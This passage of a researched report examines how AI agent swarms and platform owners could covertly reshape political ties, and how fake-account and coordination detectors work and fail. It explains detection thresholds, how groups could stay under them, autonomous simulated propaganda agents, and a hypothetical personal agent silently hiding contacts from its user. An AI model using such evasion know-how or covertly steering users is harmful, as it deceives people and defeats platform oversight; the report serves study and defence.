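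Facebook later stopped applications from collecting friend lists like this, so candidates in 2016 could not copy the method (The Week, *Facebook changes will prevent 2016 candidates from replicating Obama's social media success*). Later tools for what campaigners call relational organising, such as the texting app Outvote, which researchers studied in 2018, rely on the contacts in a supporter's phone. The supporter still decides whom to approach, and the friend can ask why.

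### Cases since 2024

Recent cases look more like the work of the Internet Research Agency than that of the Stasi. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that it had removed a network of accounts from China that posed as Sikhs. The people running the accounts had invented an activist movement called Operation K and called for protests in countries including Australia and New Zealand. Meta said it had found the accounts before they built an audience among real people.

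In July 2024 Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that people tied to Iran's government had posed as activists online to encourage protests over the war in Gaza, and that some had given protesters money. She added that Americans who dealt with them might not have known who they were, and that protesting was not in itself a sign of foreign influence. She did not say how many protesters the campaign had reached, or whether it had made any protest larger.

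In Romania's 2024 presidential election, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round after a surge of attention on TikTok. Declassified Romanian intelligence documents described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December, without a reliable estimate of how many votes the accounts had changed. Romanian journalists later reported that a domestic party had paid for part of the promotion, so it is still disputed who was responsible. The accounts changed how often people saw Georgescu, mainly through TikTok's feed algorithm, and did not need to change who knew whom.

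None of these three cases shows an operator separating two real friends or introducing two real strangers. Such operations may be rare, but the available evidence would also tend to miss them. The Stasi wrote down whose friendship it meant to destroy, and historians could read the plan after the state fell. A platform's threat report usually lists the accounts the platform removed and how many people followed them. If one of those accounts had sent private messages that turned the leaders of the tenants' and shopkeepers' associations against each other, the report might list it as just another fake profile.

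There is even less evidence about platform owners. There appears to be no public case of a company secretly changing whom it suggests to its users to help one political side, but threat reports list fake accounts, and such a change would leave none.

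## What do AI agents add?

An outside operator who wants to change political ties must map a network, choose whom to approach, win those people's trust, and get them to add or drop a tie. The Stasi and the Internet Research Agency needed large staffs for such work. AI agents can do much of it for far less money. Operators already use AI for the first three tasks, but there is very little evidence that it helps them get people to add or drop ties.

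### Why some researchers expect a new kind of threat

In a January 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI agents would differ fundamentally from older bot networks, which repeat fixed scripts. An agent with a lasting identity and a memory could stay in a community for months and gain standing there. Agents could also map a network's communities, tailor their appeals to each one, and adjust them as people responded. Swarms could work from the edge of a network rather than from its most influential positions.

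They describe these harms as "conditional claims" that may come true, and their evidence is indirect. For mapping and infiltration, they cite a 2024 study by Truong and colleagues that simulated false accounts on a social network. Their claim about working from the edge of a network rests on the study of the Gezi Park protests, whose participants were human. To show that scattered agents can affect a whole network, they cite a 2017 experiment in which Shirado and Christakis mixed simple bots into groups of people playing a coordination game. The bots helped most when they held central positions, which fits poorly with the idea of working from the edge.

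### Finding the right people

Simple programs could already collect lists of who follows whom, where a platform allowed it, and sort the accounts into communities. A language model can also read what people write to each other. In the town with the threatened hospital, a program that only counted ties would find two separate associations. A language model could go through two years of posts about parking and pick out the few tenants who still joked with shopkeepers. Anyone who wanted to keep the two sides apart would need to know who those tenants were. This is a modest projection, since the model would only have to read and summarise.

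In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, that suggest there is demand for this kind of information. The documents describe software that gathers social media data, profiles people and writes posts to suit them. They indicate that the company held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, but they don't show that GoLaxy used the profiles to approach anybody in the United States. The company denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. Profiling a politician is also different from mapping whom that politician trusts.

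There is better evidence of use in Pakistan. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, a network that Meta attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing used AI tools to identify potential targets. Its accounts posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, and praised the central government. Meta doesn't say how the tools identified targets, or whether they did so better than an officer with local knowledge would have.

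Reading more posts doesn't reveal friendships that exist only offline or in private groups, so an agent's map will have gaps where ties are strongest. Cheaper mapping is most useful to operators who want to divide a network, since those who only want to spread a rumour seldom need a map.

### Earning trust with fewer staff

Suppose an operator wants false friends to send three messages a week to each of 100,000 people. If a person needs two minutes to catch up on each conversation and reply, the work takes 10,000 hours a week, or 250 full-time staff. A language model could write the messages with a handful of people supervising it. This is the clearest saving in labour that AI agents offer, since the false accounts in most earlier trials did little more than follow people or send them a standard message.

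Operators have already adopted part of this. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) said that every covert network it described had used generative AI in some form. One Russian network invented a research institute and its analysts, and used AI to generate the analysts' photographs, life stories, research papers and videos of them speaking to camera. An influence-for-hire business in Israel connected an AI service to clusters of fake accounts, which commented automatically on posts by the business's main accounts.

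The table compares five networks from Meta's two reports of 2026.

| Network | How it tried to look genuine or popular | Accounts following its Facebook Pages | Accounts following its Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fake research institute | AI-generated analysts with photographs, videos and papers | 200 | 200 |
| Iranian network aimed mainly at Americans | Detailed personas with AI-generated pictures | 15 | 41,000 |
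| Pakistani military network | AI-generated video journalists and false local identities | 64,000 | 5,000 |
| Israeli influence-for-hire business | Automated AI comments | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Network based in France and Spain, probably working for Russians | Patriotic advertisements, followed later by political posts | 184,200 | 5,400 |

The most elaborate personas had the fewest followers. The network in France and Spain reached the largest Facebook audience by spending about $21,400 on advertisements, which needs no AI. That was roughly 12 cents for each account that followed its Pages. Five cases are too few to show what works, some of the followers may have been fake, and Meta removed some of these networks before they had much time to grow. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a more lifelike persona automatically wins more ties.

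The ties were often inactive too. The Iranian network tried to "build relationships and then introduce messaging", according to a description quoted by The Record, but its 41,000 followers hardly engaged with it. After Meta removed the accounts, the operators returned with new ones that mostly posted comments, and they stopped creating elaborate personas. If AI had let them build trusted personas with almost no effort, they would have had less reason to stop.

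These operations may not be short of labour. The Stasi had plenty of staff, as well as informers who knew their targets personally, yet opposition groups kept re-forming. An AI agent is cheaper than an informer, but it can't attend meetings in person.

### Getting someone to add or drop a tie

An operator's last job is the hardest, and recent cases show few successes. Another Iranian network, which Meta removed in 2026, posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. Its memes attracted about 79,400 followers on Instagram. When the operators wrote directly to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, nobody agreed, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Famous people receive many such offers and have staff to check them, so a volunteer who runs a tenants' group might be easier to win over.

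Operators have also entered groups where people already have ties. Meta found that another Iranian network, aimed mainly at Nigeria and South Africa, posted in local activist groups through personas such as nurses and women's rights advocates. The Israeli business sent a small cluster of bots into local Facebook groups during New York's mayoral campaign. Neither case summary mentions an account that introduced two real people or provoked a quarrel between two friends. The closest measurement is still the PacSocial trial of 2011, in which bots visibly helped to form about 13 ties between real people in three weeks. Language models would probably write more convincing introductions than those bots did, but how much more often people would accept them is unknown.

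A platform owner can prompt people more directly. In 2025 Meta sent warnings to Mexicans aged 13 to 24 who had broken no rules but had ties to accounts it had removed for involvement with criminal organisations. Meta wrote in its H1 2026 report that the messages led to more unfriending, mainly among male users and those aged 18 or younger, but it gave no figures. When it extended the campaign to other countries, it used AI to choose whom to warn. The warnings were open and meant to protect young people from cartels. They also show that an owner can pick people by their ties, write to them, and measure whether they drop those ties. An outside operator can't measure this for most of the people it contacts.

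AI agents may be better at cutting ties than at making them, because an operator can cut ties without mapping the target's network or winning anyone's trust. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could harass a politician or dissident, and the people around them, until the target withdraws from public life. Someone who closes their accounts loses all their online ties at once. The abuse might also pass for ordinary public anger. This warning is a projection, and Schroeder and colleagues don't describe a case.

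### The case for doubt

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Schroeder also led the *Science* article. The 2026 paper analyses the risks for Africa through the cases of Mali and Ethiopia. It isn't a systematic search for swarms, so its conclusion about the evidence is an informed judgement.

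The verdict is also narrower than it may sound. The paper sets out a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write or translate content.
2. People direct a set of synthetic personas.
3. Agents adapt a campaign with little supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's goals themselves.

Most of the networks in Meta's reports seem to be at the first two levels, and the Israeli business's automated comments were perhaps a step towards the third. A campaign can do harm at any level, so the lack of full autonomy is only mildly reassuring.

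The October paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first, because outsiders need local knowledge and credibility to influence a community. Language models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, and a persona that gets a region's history or slang wrong will probably be recognised as fake. An operator can pay local people to edit and post the material, but this brings back some of the cost that AI was supposed to remove and again involves people who might reveal the operation.

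Other sceptics doubt that such campaigns change minds, however well AI runs them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. Its examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. But DiResta considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. This is consistent with the study that found no sign that the Internet Research Agency's tweets had changed attitudes or votes, and with the small effect of eight weeks of covert AI persuasion on registered voters.

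But opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce research at Clemson University that followed a Russian campaign's invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. They write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what people talk about. Changing people's ties is a third aim. If agents broke up the alliance between the tenants and the shopkeepers, every resident could still want to keep the hospital, and an opinion poll would show no change.

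### When ties change as a side effect

Bots can also change how people interact without anyone intending it. In January 2024 researchers studied CommentRobot, a language-model bot that comments on posts on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service. Posts that received a bot comment went on to get 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Much of the extra discussion was between human users rather than with the bot. The analysis covered 106,000 posts by 64,000 users, and the team supported it with a randomised experiment on 348 people. The analysis measured activity under individual posts, so it doesn't show whether people who talked there stayed in touch.

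Results from Reddit were more mixed. A University of Notre Dame study examined nearly 70 million posts from 2005 to 2019, before today's language models. As bots became more active, people interacted with a wider variety of people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions, according to ScienceBlog's *Social Media Bots Create More Chatter But Less Meaningful Conversation, Research Shows*. If the same happens in political groups, bots could spread news of a march further while weakening the close relationships that seem to get people to vote. Modern bots are better at conversation, which could make either effect larger.

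A third experiment gave AI to the participants themselves. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 Americans discussed contested political topics in 60 sessions. The design closely matched the same team's experiment with 711 people, in which members of small chat groups could change groups between rounds. In 20 sessions people wrote everything themselves, and in the other 40 the language model GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send with a click. Half of these 40 sessions offered "individual" help, with the model told to reinforce each person's own view, even if that was divisive. The other half offered "relational" help, with the model told to also acknowledge what other members thought.

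The main measure was assortativity, which runs from −1 to +1 and is high when people with similar views share groups. With relational help, it fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, significantly more than without AI. About a third of people changed groups after each round in every condition, so the AI didn't make them more likely to move. It affected which groups they chose, although it never suggested one.

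The evidence that AI divided people is weaker. Individual help didn't significantly change assortativity, though it pushed the average opinions of different groups further apart. The team's two experiments may share participants, so they don't independently confirm each other. Everyone in a session had the same kind of help, whereas an outside operator would control only a few members of a group, and the experiment doesn't show what those few could do.

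### Simulated manipulators

Simulations let researchers test manipulation that would be unethical to try on real people. In a University of Southern California study, language-model agents received a shared goal and ran a propaganda campaign without further direction. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) says the agents wrote their own posts, copied what had worked for their teammates and echoed one another. In the condition where they made decisions together, they also chose to seek out receptive audiences and promote each other (The Washington Times, 2026). TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a system that runs a whole campaign, also only in simulation.

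These studies are good evidence that the agents can coordinate, but because the audience was also simulated, they are weak evidence of how people would respond. The agents' tactics may also be less original than they seem, since language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of real propaganda campaigns.

Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, used simpler agents that follow fixed rules. Fifty agents gossip about how honest the others are, and one of them always lies and tries to persuade the rest that it is honest. An agent's acquaintance with another is the number of times it has heard from or about that agent. The chance that it will choose that agent as a topic is proportional to

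acquaintance^S

where S is about 3.16 for ordinary agents. If an agent has heard from or about the liar twice as often as anyone else, it is about nine times as likely to talk about the liar as about any other single agent, since 2^3.16 ≈ 9. A liar that sends enough messages therefore becomes the subject everyone discusses. When Kainz and colleagues made the agents choose topics at random instead, the liar's influence collapsed in every type of network they tried.

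The manipulation worked by capturing attention, without adding or cutting ties, and its success depended on the rule for choosing topics. Real people probably behave somewhere between the two rules, but the simulation can't show where. Simulations that replace fixed rules with language models have a similar weakness, since the results can depend on which model simulates the people. Simulated people also have no old friends with whom to check a new acquaintance's odd claim about a neighbour.

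### Personal agents as go-betweens

The AI agents discussed so far work for an operator. Personal agents work for the user, and some, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can already write to the user's contacts. They would matter far more for political ties if they also suggested whom to contact or decided which messages and invitations the user saw.

Suppose Nadia, the tenant, asks her agent to find people who might help save the hospital. The agent proposes three tenants and leaves out a shopkeeper who has been saying the same things. She has no reason to suspect that anyone is missing, just as users of a people recommender can't see the suggestions it withheld. The company that made the agent could do this to all its users by changing their agents' instructions. That would give it much the same power as a platform owner, without owning the network where the tenants and shopkeepers talk.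 Meta would have both powers, since it also runs Facebook and Instagram.

The maker of a personal agent might have more power than a social network in one respect, because people give the agent access to their email and messages, which include the close relationships that matter most for turnout. An outside operator needs a person's consent for each new tie, whereas a user may give an agent general permission once and then stop checking. The experiment by Huq and colleagues suggests that this could happen easily. People sent 96.3% of the AI suggestions they used unchanged, and the two kinds of help differed in the wording of the model's instructions.

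A personal agent could also protect its user by screening invitations, and a careful one might stop many of the approaches that worked on Facebook and Twitter users in the 2010s. Operators would then have a reason to tailor their invitations to the agent instead of the person, and whether a false neighbour got through would depend on how well the agent judged strangers.

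## Could such manipulation be detected?

Structural manipulation can leave evidence in the form of false accounts, accounts that secretly work together, or a change in the network that nothing else explains. Social media companies have found millions of false and coordinated accounts. But when the accounts belong to real people, or when the platform's owner has altered its suggestions of whom to connect with, the change in the network may be the only evidence.

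| Evidence | What an investigator would need | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts | The whole friendship network, refused friend requests, login records | The platform |
| Coordination | Who followed, invited or shared what, and when | The platform; outsiders can see some public posts and follows |
| An unexplained change in the network | Which suggestions people received, which ones the company withheld, and when its rules changed | The platform; outsiders can reconstruct a little with volunteers' help |

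The platform has the best evidence in every row. This helps to catch an outside operator but makes a dishonest platform owner very hard to catch.

### Fake accounts and their friends

Methods that look for fake accounts in the friendship network usually assume that fakes struggle to make real friends. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a program called SybilRank on this assumption ("Sybil" is researchers' term for a fake identity). It works roughly as follows:

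1. Staff check a few accounts in each community by hand, and the program gives an equal share of "trust" to each one that proves real.
2. The program divides each account's trust equally among its friends, and repeats this for a small number of rounds.
3. It stops before trust has had time to spread evenly through the network.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

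Suppose four tenants are all friends with one another, as are three fake accounts, and one tenant has accepted a friend request from one of the fakes. If a different tenant starts with all the trust, then after three rounds the tenants have between 0.062 and 0.074 per friend and the fakes between 0.014 and 0.019, because little trust has crossed the single tie between the groups. Two more accepted requests, so that each fake is friends with a different one of the three tenants who started with no trust, close most of this gap. The tenants then have between 0.042 and 0.049 per friend and the fakes 0.032.

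The same thing happened at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, where the team ran SybilRank on 11 million users in 2011. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 5% of the accounts that users reported. Further up the list, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes secret, so outsiders can't tell how many SybilRank missed.

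SybilRank would probably have missed the 102 fake profiles that researchers ran on Facebook in the same year. Those profiles befriended about 30 real users each, whereas 80% of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest had no more than 10 friends, real or fake. Cao and colleagues note that users had flagged almost all of the 20 profiles that Facebook blocked.

*Integro*, a later method, predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fake accounts and gives their ties less weight. Boshmaf (2016), whose team had run the Facebook profiles, reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. SybilRank was already about 90% right at the bottom of its list, so the gain presumably came higher up the list. Integro could be unfair to political groups, though. An organiser who accepts every request looks like a likely victim, so genuine newcomers connected only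 to that organiser might rank low.

Facebook can also use refused friend requests to detect fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a program that judges new accounts by who they send friend requests to and how those people respond. Given one fake and one real account chosen at random, it would rate the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time, even when the accounts had sent only a few requests. Outsiders can't copy this method, because only the platform can see which requests were refused.

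### Accounts that act together

Other methods search for groups of accounts that do the same things at the same time, regardless of how many friends each account has. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to find accounts that had "liked" the same Pages within a short period. The program starts from a few Likes and finds users who liked most of the same Pages in the same period. It then adjusts the period and swaps some of the Pages to include more such users, repeating until the group stops growing.

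The real limits are secret, but the paper gives an example in which 20 accounts are suspicious if they all like the same five Pages within a week. A large group of accounts could stay under this limit by adding only about three Likes a day to each Page, which would slow a campaign but not stop it.

The team checked 22 of the groups that CopyCatch found in February 2013, and all of them involved deceit. Fake accounts were responsible for only five, while 13 came from malicious browser extensions that pressed "Like" from real people's accounts. So accounts can act together even when each belongs to a real person who doesn't know about the others.

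*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to other actions, including follows on Instagram. Its program, SynchroTrap, counts two follows as matching if they have the same target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It divides the number of matches by the total number of actions the two accounts took, counting each matching pair once. If two accounts each follow five people and four of these follows match, their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The program links similar accounts into groups and flags the large ones.

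In one month of 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 groups, including about 590,000 through their Instagram follows. SybilRank had placed some of these accounts in the middle or near the top of its list, which suggests the two methods work best together.

Security staff found that over 99% of a random sample of the flagged accounts were malicious. The precision was this high partly because Facebook discarded groups with fewer than 200 accounts. The 137 people who each sent more than 500 invitations to a Stop the Steal group would have fallen below that limit, even if they had acted at exactly the same times. An operator trying to divide two local associations might need only a handful of accounts.

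Researchers outside a platform seldom have the exact times of accounts' actions, but they can sometimes download public lists of who follows whom. The method in *CatchSync*, by Jiang, Cui and colleagues, uses only these lists. It flags an account when the people it follows are very similar to each other, in measures such as their number of followers, but unlike the people most users follow. On Twitter it found about three million accounts that each followed exactly 20 people from the same small set.

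*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a more general method for outsiders. Researchers pick a kind of behaviour, such as posting images, and record which accounts posted which images. They then build a network in which similar accounts have strong ties, and drop the weak ties to see which groups remain. The team applied the method to five campaigns on Twitter, including some around US elections and the Hong Kong protests. It shows which accounts behave too much alike to be independent, but not whether they are hiding anything, since genuine protesters also post the same pictures on the same evening.

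### What the accuracy figures measure

| Method | Published result | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| SybilRank | About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake | Staff inspected samples at Tuenti |
| CopyCatch | 22 of 22 groups involved deceit | Investigators examined random groups on Facebook |
| SynchroTrap | Over 99% of flagged accounts were malicious | Security staff inspected samples on Facebook and Instagram |
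| CatchSync | 75% of accounts classified correctly on Twitter, 69% on Weibo | Five students labelled 1,000 accounts on each |
| CatchSync | 99% of suspicious accounts found on Twitter, 97% on Weibo | Accounts with names that a script seemed to have written |

The first three results give the share of each program's alarms that were right, but not the share of hostile accounts it found. A program that raised only one alarm a year could also have 100% of its alarms right.

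The two CatchSync results differ so much because of how the team chose the accounts. The students labelled only 173 of the 1,000 Twitter accounts as suspicious. By the usual definition of accuracy, a program that labelled no accounts as suspicious would have scored 83%, higher than CatchSync's 75%. The 99% result comes from a shorter paper by the same team, *Detecting Suspicious Following Behavior in Multimillion-Node Social Networks* (2014). The accounts it tested had names such as "Buy" followed by two letters and two digits, and a date of birth of 1 January, so a simple search would also have found them.

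### Accounts run by language models

These figures all date from 2016 or earlier and mostly concern spammers, so they don't show how well these methods would work on accounts run by language models. Meta's 2026 threat reports describe several networks that relied on AI and that Meta found and removed, so at least some such operations can be detected. But the reports cover only the networks that Meta caught, so they can't show what share it missed.

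Some detection signals will become weaker. Schroeder and colleagues point out that detectors of coordination generally rely on accounts being more alike than would be expected by chance. Language models can give each account its own face, slang and posting times, so repeated text and fixed posting rhythms will become less useful for detection. SybilRank's designers also assumed that accounts that cost little to run would be unable to befriend many real people, which may become less true as AI agents make patient conversation cheap. Still, the most elaborate AI personas in Meta's reports had few followers on Facebook, so the assumption may hold for longer than AI's capabilities would imply.

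Other signals depend less on what an account writes, such as whether people refuse its requests and where its operator logs in from. SynchroTrap is based on the idea that hostile accounts act together because attackers have few machines, little staff time and customers with deadlines. Language models save staff time, but someone who wants the tenants and shopkeepers to fall out before the council votes on the hospital still has a deadline.

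Schroeder and colleagues recommend detection as a way to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they don't expect it to stop every swarm. They also suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. These tests would find some of the detectors' weaknesses, but a detector that does well against simulated swarms might fail against an operator who behaves differently.

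### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when hostile accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are hostile, and its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 9,000 hostile accounts and about 100,000 others, so about 92% of the flags would be false alarms.

| | Hostile accounts | Genuine accounts |
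|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,990 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,990 flags, or about 8%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 11,000 genuine accounts.

Staff could check the flagged accounts by hand. Tuenti's reviewers checked about 300 reports an hour, and at that speed this would take about 360 hours. But most of the fakes at Tuenti were spammers, and a political persona with two years of plausible posts is much harder to judge. At half an hour each, checking the same accounts would take 27 people a year.

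A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it also catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts that the first test flagged, it leaves 8,100 hostile and about 1,000 genuine accounts, so 89% of the flags are right. In politics the mistakes would often be related. Somebody who has just joined a campaign, accepts requests from strangers and shares whatever the campaign shares could look suspicious on every test.

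These errors matter more when the concern is people's connections to each other. If the platform suspended every account it flagged, it would cut off about 100,000 real people from everyone they knew there. If many of them were new activists, the platform would do more damage to political networks than most operators could.

### When everyone involved is real

If a false account introduces two real people and then disappears, a test of either person's account would find nothing wrong. An investigator would have to know how they met.

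Detecting such manipulation is hard even with good records. When Mitter and colleagues traced the new ties in the PacSocial trial, about a third had no visible prompt, perhaps because some of the people had met offline.

The platform can check who sent the invitations, as Facebook did after Stop the Steal. Its records showed that a few people did much of the recruiting, but the records of a church or football club with one very active volunteer would look similar. To call it manipulation, investigators would also need to know whether the inviters had lied about who they were or whom they worked for. As of 2021, nobody had reported a program that could automatically tell honest from dishonest coordination.

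### Auditing a platform from outside

When a platform's owner changes a recommender, outsiders can usually see only the results. They can still learn something by running an experiment, as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's feed algorithm in 2023.

In an audit of this kind, researchers recruit consenting users and randomly assign each one to a version of the service, so that any later difference between the groups must come from the version and not from the kind of people who chose it. They record what people see, in this case through a browser extension, and compare whom each group follows. Gauthier and colleagues also checked the feeds from before the experiment and, as expected, found no difference between the groups.

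This requires contacting many people. The survey firm contacted 13,265, of whom 4,965 finished the study. Only 2,387 let the researchers collect lists of the accounts they followed, and 599 ran the extension at the end. The extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, so it didn't record what people saw on their phones.

The small numbers limit what such an audit can detect. Among people who switched the algorithm on, the share who followed a conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.0. The study would probably have missed an effect half as large, which would take about four times as many people to measure equally well.

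Audits are also slow. The experiment ended in September 2023, and *Nature* published the results in February 2026. The researchers acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without their knowledge. If a company could identify the volunteers, it could show them unmanipulated suggestions, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

The design worked because X let users choose between two feeds. If users can't turn off a people recommender, auditors can't assign anyone to go without it. They can only collect the suggestions that volunteers receive, and it's hard to know what those suggestions would have been without manipulation.

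Suppose 200 tenants each send auditors 20 suggestions of whom to follow, and none of the 4,000 is a shopkeeper. Somebody may have written a rule to keep the two groups apart, but a recommender that suggests only friends of friends could produce the same result if none of the tenants' contacts followed a shopkeeper. A better test would use only tenants whose contacts do follow shopkeepers, because a friends-of-friends recommender without such a rule should sometimes suggest shopkeepers to them. But the auditors would then need to know whom the tenants' contacts follow, and those contacts haven't agreed to take part.

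### A planned change or an ordinary burst?

Elections and protests also change networks within a few weeks, as people look for allies, join groups and drop friends who support the other side. Researchers could link the rise in new ties on Twitter in 2010 to "Who to Follow" because they knew the launch date. If a company had quietly made a similar change a month before an election, outsiders might well have attributed the rise to the election.

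The platform's records could often settle the question. Suppose they show how each new tie between a tenant and a shopkeeper came about:

| Month | Ties from suggestions | Ties formed in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 60 | 40 |
| Month before an election | 120 | 80 |
| Month after a quarrel over parking | 30 | 20 |
| Month after a rule against suggesting them to each other | 5 | 40 |

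An election or a quarrel should affect both columns, while a hidden rule mainly affects the first. The numbers are invented, and real ones would be messier because some people who no longer get a suggestion would find each other by searching. Still, an inspector with access to such records would have a fair chance of finding the rule. Outsiders can see only the total, which falls by about half whether the cause is the quarrel or the rule.

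Researchers could test how well a method tells planned changes from ordinary ones by secretly rearranging the ties in some networks, leaving others alone, and checking whether the method identifies the rearranged networks. The published tests of SybilRank, CopyCatch, SynchroTrap and CatchSync didn't do this. The CopyCatch and CatchSync teams came closest, by planting groups of false accounts in artificial networks. CopyCatch caught nearly all the members of large groups but had trouble with groups barely large enough to count as suspicious. CatchSync's accuracy in the largest network fell from 96% to 76% when half of the planted accounts' follows went to ordinary users.

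These tests involved fake followers, who have few normal ties. Rearranged ties between real people would be harder to detect, because everyone would still have the kind of friends that people normally have. Experiments in which a program changed people's ties would be a good place to start studying this. McKee and colleagues could tell that their planner's networks were unusually dense because they also had groups whose ties the planner had not touched. But a country has only one network of Facebook friendships, and nobody can say for certain what it would have looked like if Facebook had never suggested any.

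## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences against structural manipulation make ties slower to form or make it harder to hide who is behind them. Platform owners run nearly all of these defences, so the defences can restrain outside operators but seldom the owners themselves. They also hinder honest campaigners, who often need to recruit strangers quickly too.

| Defence | Outside operator | Platform owner | Main cost to honest users |
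|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on follows and invitations | Slowed, unless it has many accounts | Free to ignore them | Volunteers recruit more slowly |
| No suggestions of political groups | Loses free promotion, can still invite | Restrained only if outsiders check | New campaigns are harder to find |
| Suggesting ties that reduce division | Weakened in simulations | Gains a new tool | Nobody asks users whether they want it |
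| Proof that an account is a person | Pays more for each account | Not affected | Excludes some people, endangers others |
| Transparency and audit laws | Restrained through the platform | Restrained, slowly | Some loss of privacy |
| Telling users who is behind a suggestion | Sometimes exposed | Can leave things out | Very little |

### Limits on invitations and follows

Rate limits can stop a small operation, as Twitter's did when they cut short a trial of partisan accounts that was published in 2021. But they usually apply to each account separately. At 30 invitations a day, a person with one account needs 17 days to invite 500 people, while an operator with 1,000 accounts can send 30,000 invitations in a day.

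Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared temporary "break the glass" measures, including a limit of 100 group invitations per person per day. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the first Stop the Steal group had more than 360,000 members when Facebook banned it on 5 November, two days after the vote. Facebook later lowered the limit to 30, but its internal review found that the groups "were regardless able to grow substantially".

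Even blocking the most active inviters completely would probably have kept out only about a fifth of the members, plus anyone those members invited.

Facebook kept the invitation limits after the election but switched off some other measures, which some staff thought was too early. After the attack on the Capitol, it hurried to restore many of them. Rosen (2021), Facebook's head of integrity, replied in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had removed measures gradually as warning signs faded and had left many in place until the inauguration. In 2021, according to NDTV (2021), Facebook also required moderators of groups with many rule-breaking members to approve posts for a time, and temporarily barred repeat offenders from creating groups.

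Facebook's clearest estimate of the effect of friction is for sharing posts rather than forming connections. In 2019, one of its data scientists calculated that limiting the spread of posts reshared along a chain of users would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the number of misleading political photos. The company used this limit sparingly because it also held back harmless posts.

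Limits on invitations have the same drawback. Suppose the tenants learn that the council will vote on the hospital in three weeks. A volunteer with 300 contacts can invite them all in three days under the higher limit but needs ten days under the lower one. The lower limit doesn't slow the governing party, because its supporters are already in its groups.

Automatic enforcement can take a movement offline as well as slow it down. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition opposed to Donald Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta called the suspension an error. According to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down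 No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, Meta first mentioned very frequent posting, then said that its systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts. An operator mapping a network would also read profiles quickly, so a system that catches such operators may well catch legitimate users of AI tools too.

Wallace writes that by June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. That would be an improvement, but an average error rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes affect organisers on the day of a march, when their behaviour is most unusual.

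### Leaving political groups out of suggestions

A platform can also stop recommending political groups altogether. A 2019 test gave Facebook good reason to consider this. An employee set up an account for an invented conservative mother, "Carol Smith", and within a week Facebook was suggesting a page that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory.

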